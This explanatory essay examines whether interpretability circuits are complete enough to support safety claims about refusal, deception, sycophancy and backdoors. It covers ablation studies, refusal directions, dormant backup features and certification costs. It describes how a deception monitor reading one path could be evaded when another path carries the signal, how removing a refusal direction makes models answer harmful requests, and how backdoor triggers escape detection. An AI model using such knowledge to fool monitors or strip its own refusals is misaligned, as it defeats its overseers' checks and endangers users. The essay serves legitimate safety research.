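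Whether a behaviour seems to have one stable circuit or a different one for each example can also depend on the size of the circuit's parts. The parts that recurred across a task made up 88.6% of a typical example's circuit when circuits were built from whole heads and blocks, but only 3.9% when they were built from single neurons, even though the neuron circuits were much more specific to their task. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B gave results close to those for neurons.

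To show that a behaviour has two mechanisms, researchers would need two circuits whose components do the same things in isolation as they do in the intact model. They would also have to disable the parts unique to one circuit and find that the model can still use the other. Chen and colleagues' removal experiment does not settle whether the model can do this, because they also removed the 96 edges that the circuits share.

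## Which claims about safety behaviour need a complete circuit

A circuit can omit a second mechanism and still be good evidence about safety. Suppose researchers find a few attention heads that help a model refuse dangerous requests. They could make several claims about them:

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | These heads help to produce refusals | Evidence that the heads add nothing |
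| Control | Changing these heads changes how often the model refuses | A good experiment in which the refusal rate stays the same |
| Exclusivity | Nothing else makes the model refuse | One other route to refusal |
| Generalisation | The model will also refuse dangerous requests that nobody has tested | One kind of dangerous request that it answers |

A partial circuit is enough to support claims of contribution and control, because these claims concern only the heads that the researchers found. If changing those heads changes the refusal rate, finding 20 more heads with the same effect won't make the claim false. The researchers still need controls to show that they didn't simply damage the model. It is harder to show that a head does not contribute, because a backup can hide the head's effect.

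A claim that a circuit is the only source of a behaviour also covers every part outside the circuit, so a single omission can refute it. What counts as an omission depends on how people will use the claim. If they want to know what produces refusals in the intact model, the circuit must include every active contributor but can leave out dormant backups. If they want to know whether disabling the circuit would end refusals, it must also include any backup that would take over, and they need the removal test. To predict the effect of disabling only some of the heads, they need the stricter test that damages the circuit and the full model in the same way.

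To claim that a safety behaviour generalises, researchers need a circuit that is complete over inputs. It has to include parts that would become active on requests nobody has tried, even if those parts never act as backups. A related test, which Gao and Gao call completeness under selection, is whether the named heads still perform the same function on prompts that weren't used to choose them. Predicting that refusals will persist also requires knowing which parts can counteract them, because a jailbreak could leave the refusal heads active but outweigh their effect. Researchers can predict that a dangerous behaviour will stay absent only if they know every route that could produce it. An attribution graph's completeness score can't establish either prediction, since it covers only what is active on one prompt.

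A statistical claim about how often a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't need a circuit. If a model refuses all of 300 dangerous requests drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 1% of requests from that source. But people who write jailbreaks don't choose their requests at random. Amodei hopes to block all jailbreaks, and a random sample can't show that no possible input would work.

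### A monitor that reads one path

Suppose a model sometimes deceives its users, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever path A carries the signal to deceive. The signal was on path A in every test, so the monitor caught every deception. But the model also has a path B that can carry the same signal. Whether this matters depends on when path B is active, and on whether the developers only read path A or try to prevent deception by blocking it.

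| When path B carries the signal | Reading A | Blocking A |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever A does | Catches the deception | Fails, because B still carries the signal |
| Only when A is disabled | Catches the deception | Fails, because B takes over |
| On inputs where A is silent | Misses the deception | Fails on those inputs |

An account that omits path B can therefore be good enough for monitoring deception but useless for blocking it. Monitoring relies on the claim that the model never deceives without using path A. Ablating A can't confirm this, because the claim is about the model with A intact. To test it, the developers need to find deceptions in more varied situations and check whether A was active each time.

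A dormant backup could still make the monitor fail later. If the developers train the model to avoid setting off the alarm, the training might weaken A and leave B to carry the signal. The monitor would then miss deceptions it used to catch.

The developers wouldn't have to list the paths if A and B both fed a later step that deception requires. Reading that step would catch deception by either path, and blocking it would stop both. Research on refusal gives some idea of how often such a bottleneck might exist and how well people can verify it.

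### Removing a refusal circuit

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits in three models before giving them safety training. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B had only been pre-trained, while Mistral-7B had been instruction-tuned. All three already refused some harmful requests. The researchers searched for small sets of MLP neurons, less than 1% of the total, that would produce refusals when run alone and whose removal would make the model comply. They then removed each circuit and measured refusals on 159 harmful requests. As a control, they removed a random set with the same number of neurons from each part of the network.

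| Model | Refusals when intact | Without the circuit | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 0.6% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 0.6% | 42% |

The circuits clearly matter more than random neurons, which supports a claim of control. But removing random neurons from Qwen caused almost two-thirds as large a drop as removing the circuit, so part of the circuit's effect may be general damage. In Llama, the drop from random removal was about a third as large as the drop from circuit removal. Damage seems less of a worry in Llama because the share of requests it answered harmfully hardly changed after random removal (48% to 49%) but rose to 91% after circuit removal. In Qwen, random removal raised that share from 33% to 64%. The researchers tried only one random set per model, so we don't know how much the results vary between sets.

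The near-absence of refusals after removal shows that what was left of each model could hardly refuse these requests. It does not establish exclusivity, because removing one early step that several refusal mechanisms share, like A1 in the earlier example, would produce the same result. The search also trained the rest of the model to comply by choosing which neurons to leave in it, so the low refusal rate is partly a result of the method, even though the test requests were new.

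Yu and colleagues call their circuits "functionally complete", meaning that each circuit can refuse on its own. When tested in isolation, each circuit refused every harmful request, while the intact models refused only 16–48% of them, so the circuits don't faithfully reproduce the models' behaviour. The test also included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether an isolated circuit can recognise harm or would refuse any request.

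Independent searches at the same stage of training found circuits with an average overlap of only 26%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model implements refusal redundantly. If two circuits with this overlap are the same size, removing one also removes about 41% of the other's neurons. As with the two IOI circuits that share 96 edges, we can't tell whether the second circuit could work if only the first one's unshared neurons were removed.

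An incomplete circuit may still be useful. Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the neurons in a refusal circuit and compared this with training the same number of random neurons. Over four runs of supervised training, Llama gave harmful answers to an average of 5% of requests when the circuit was trained and 20% when random neurons were trained. The averages were 11% and 20% for Qwen, and 5% and 13% for Mistral. Finding more refusal neurons elsewhere would not undermine this result, because the researchers claim only that these neurons are a good place to train.

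During safety training, the overlap between circuits from successive stages fell from 98% to 78%, even though each search started from the previous circuit. Anyone who relies on a circuit to predict a model's refusals therefore has to check it again after further training.

### Dormant refusal features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of backups in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, for a small set of learned features whose removal would turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In total, they collected 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

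77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on prompts where they seemed to be needed. Leaving these inactive features out of the removal reduced the number of prompts on which it worked from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. The researchers conclude that removing the active features switches on some of the inactive ones, which then help to restore the refusal. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit behave in the same way.

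But these features may not be backups for refusal specifically. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features became active on chat-format tokens after the researchers removed the active set, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. In these models, a token's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so activity at the opening marker can't be a response to the harmful request, which comes later. Removing the active set would have the same effect there if the request were harmless. The redundant features may be responding to damage in general, even if their activity then affects whether the model refuses.

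Another experiment links them to refusal, at least in Gemma. When Prakash and colleagues activated the redundant features at the opening marker, Gemma described meditation as harmful or refused to discuss it. Llama only produced garbled sentences containing the word "no". As a control, the researchers also removed random active features, which produced harmful answers to no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma. This shows that the selected sets matter, but it doesn't test the dormant features separately. That would require checking whether randomly chosen silent features make as much difference as these did.

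If the dormant features are real backups, a list of the features active during refusals would not be enough to predict what happens when someone disables those features. Conditional co-ablation could help find the backups missing from the list. The list could still be a good account of how the model refuses when nobody has interfered with it.

### One direction, many components

The evidence for redundant features seems to conflict with an influential earlier result. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) argued that refusal depends on one direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed pattern across the stream's dimensions that can be present in larger or smaller amounts. The chat models studied refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and produce unsafe answers, and adding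 it made them refuse harmless instructions. The researchers call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but this is a weaker kind of sufficiency than circuit studies test, because the rest of the model was still running.

Many redundant components can write to the same direction in the residual stream, and their contributions add up. Suppose that ten heads each add 1 to the refusal direction and the model refuses when the total is at least 5. The model still refuses after any five heads are removed, because the total is still 5. Removing heads one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them matters. Removing the direction itself takes the total to 0, whichever heads wrote to it, so the model stops refusing.

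In this example, the final decision depends only on the direction. A circuit that lists four of the ten heads is incomplete because it omits the other six that write to the direction. Knowing the direction doesn't explain why some requests cause the heads to write to it and others don't, and predicting which jailbreaks will work requires knowing this.

The results of Prakash and colleagues are consistent with this. They began their search with the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, so the dormant backup features they found probably add to that direction when they activate. Removing the direction would then remove their contribution too.

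Later research found that more than one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for such directions and found cones of them with up to five dimensions. Any mixture of a cone's basis directions also controls refusal, as long as none has a negative weight. They also found that directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily independent, because changing one can cause later layers to change the other. They therefore looked for directions that don't affect each other anywhere in the model, and still found several.

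A model can have several independent refusal directions that are not backups for each other. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests. If two directions were interchangeable, removing either one alone would have little effect. A sum could explain their results better. Suppose two directions each contribute 3 to a total, and the model refuses when the total reaches 5. Removing either direction leaves 3, so the model complies, but adding 5 along either direction to a harmless request causes a refusal. An account of refusal that includes only one of these directions is incomplete, even though removing that direction ends refusals.

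Whether an account of refusal is complete also depends on which refusals it should cover. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including responses to harmful, ambiguous and impossible requests. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said that an AI has no body.

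Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals for safety reasons, but the models still declined about 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. The direction therefore explains safety refusals better than refusals in general. This is hard to reconcile with their results on a combined test set, where removing one safety direction reversed only 2–14% of refusals, while removing a direction based on all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 70–87%. The mix of requests in that set might explain the discrepancy. Either way, a large common component seems to coexist with parts specific to particular kinds of refusal. The learned features show a similar pattern, with a small shared core and a long tail of specialised features.

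A model may also represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, describes research by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for the two. Under some jailbreaks, the models stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction might catch such requests, but one that reads only the refusal direction could miss them, even if that direction perfectly accounts for when the model refuses.

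### What researchers can certify

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's internal workings. Its method keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, then issues a certificate. For each certificate, the chance of asserting a false claim is at most 5%.

The cost depends on how close the claim is to being false. Suppose that an intervention works with probability s, and researchers want to certify that it works with probability greater than t. The expected number of trials is at least

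ln(1/0.05) ÷ [s ln(s/t) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − t))]

The minimum is about 58 trials if t is 0.9 and the true value s is 0.98, and about 5,200 if s is 0.91. In practice, the circuit certificates needed a median of three times this minimum.

He and colleagues distinguish existential claims, which concern control, from universal claims, which concern exclusivity. Finding one sufficient set proves the existential claim that some set of at most three heads is enough, but the universal claim that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. The team tested such claims on seven instruction-tuned models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, using IOI, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. They registered their claims about sufficient sets in advance, along with predictions of how much computation certifying them would take, and certified 220 of the 223 they tested.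 The other three were too close to the threshold to settle within the computation limit. In 89% of the successful cases, the computation used fell within the predicted range.

Certifying a sufficient set took between 32 and about 45,000 trials. Showing that no single head was enough took roughly 700 to 2,600 trials at the 90% threshold, and ruling out every pair took 110,000 to 330,000. The number of trials needed to support a universal claim rises quickly with the size of the sets it covers. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs but about 6.3 million sets of three. Even at two trials per set, about the low end for pairs, ruling out all the triples would take more than 12 million trials.

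These certificates do not show that a circuit is complete. A set of heads counts as sufficient if replacing its outputs at the last token with those from another prompt makes the model give the other prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads are sufficient for IOI because the rest of the model completes the task. The certified set can therefore leave out the name movers, their backups and everything earlier in the circuit. Even the universal certificates rule out only smaller sufficient sets, and there may be others of the same size.

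For refusal, the claim was that removing some direction would make a model refuse less than 10% of harmful requests. He and colleagues had between 115 and 195 candidate directions for each model and certified the claim for one of them in each of the five models that refused most often. This took 120 to 200 live trials per model, after several thousand trials to choose the candidates. Removing the direction cut refusals from 65–91% of 572 harmful requests to at most 1.4%. The team also certified that adding a direction makes these models refuse more than 90% of harmless requests.

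This is strong evidence of control, and it suggests that very few refusals of these requests can bypass the removed direction. It doesn't rule out other directions that would work as well, because one direction was enough to support the claim. The result also applies only to the 572 requests and to a narrow definition of refusal, which required a standard refusal phrase within the first 12 tokens of the response. A model that refused later or produced nonsense would count as not refusing.

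Universal claims are practical to certify when the list of candidates is short. For two smaller models, He and colleagues certified that adding any one of the candidate directions would not make the model refuse half of harmless requests. This took about 1,400 trials for one model and 1,500 for the other. But the certificate covers only the directions on the list. To claim that nothing else in the model produces a behaviour, researchers would need a list of every possible mechanism.

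A certificate can also become outdated if the model is trained further. The team examined ten training runs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. All ten models answered 91–99% of IOI sentences correctly, but the smallest sufficient set the team found ranged from one head to five. In one run, the size of that set changed 12 times across the checkpoints examined after step 20,000, although accuracy never fell below 94% in that period. A safety mechanism could likewise change after a developer certifies it, even if the model's answers look the same.

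### Deception, sycophancy and backdoors

Studies of other safety behaviours mostly test whether a set of parts is sufficient or has a large effect. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for attention heads that make a model write a deceptive sentence. It defines the circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked heads that reduces the sentence's probability by at least half. It then tests the same heads on new examples and in four other environments, and compares them with random heads from the same layers. These are good tests of control, and the new environments provide some evidence about generalisation. But they do not test completeness, because a circuit can meet the definition while half of the original probability remains.

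*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a network of ten features related to deception. Two of them, for hiding information and for secrecy, have the most connections to the others. The study compared the effect of changing these two together with the effect of changing 28 other pairs from the network. Suppressing the two scored 100%, compared with an average of 45.8% for the other pairs, and amplifying them scored 17.3%, compared with 3.7%. The comparison establishes that these two features have more influence than the others in the network, but it can't detect deception that uses none of the ten.

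Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ablates all of a model's attention heads and then restores the most important ones in order. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring 2 of the 208 heads brought sycophancy back to its normal rate of 32%. In Phi-4, restoring a single head raised it to 41%, although the intact model was sycophantic only 1% of the time. That head can evidently produce sycophancy, but something else in the intact model nearly always prevents it. In Mistral-7B, none of the restored sets produced any sycophantic answers. Restoring heads tests whether they are sufficient to produce sycophancy, but testing whether they form the complete circuit would require removing them.

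Some evidence suggests that such a test would find more routes. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect when a model would give up a correct answer under user pressure. The classifiers found the signal in the residual stream and the MLPs as well as in attention heads, although changing a few heads in the middle layers reduced sycophancy most effectively. The MLPs might carry the signal without affecting the answer, so this does not prove that a second route exists. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) acknowledges that earlier research on attention heads of this kind did not establish the full mechanism.

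A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, which was trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The paper traces a circuit in three phases and reports that the whole circuit passes through a bottleneck at one token position. If that is right, a monitor could read the bottleneck even if researchers hadn't identified every component that feeds it, as in the example with paths A and B.

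According to the same study, the monitor would miss the trigger's signal if it searched the middle layers for French-like representations, because the signal takes a different form there. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that some of the heads involved in such triggers also process ordinary French and German. Unusual activity may therefore not be a reliable warning sign, and blocking the heads could affect normal language use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise warns that corrupting the whole bottleneck can weaken the trigger but also damage the model's normal abilities.

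Researchers could trace this backdoor because they knew the trigger. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model wants to know whether it has any backdoor. Even a complete circuit for the Latin phrase would not answer that, because a different trigger could use a different route that stays inactive until somebody types that trigger.
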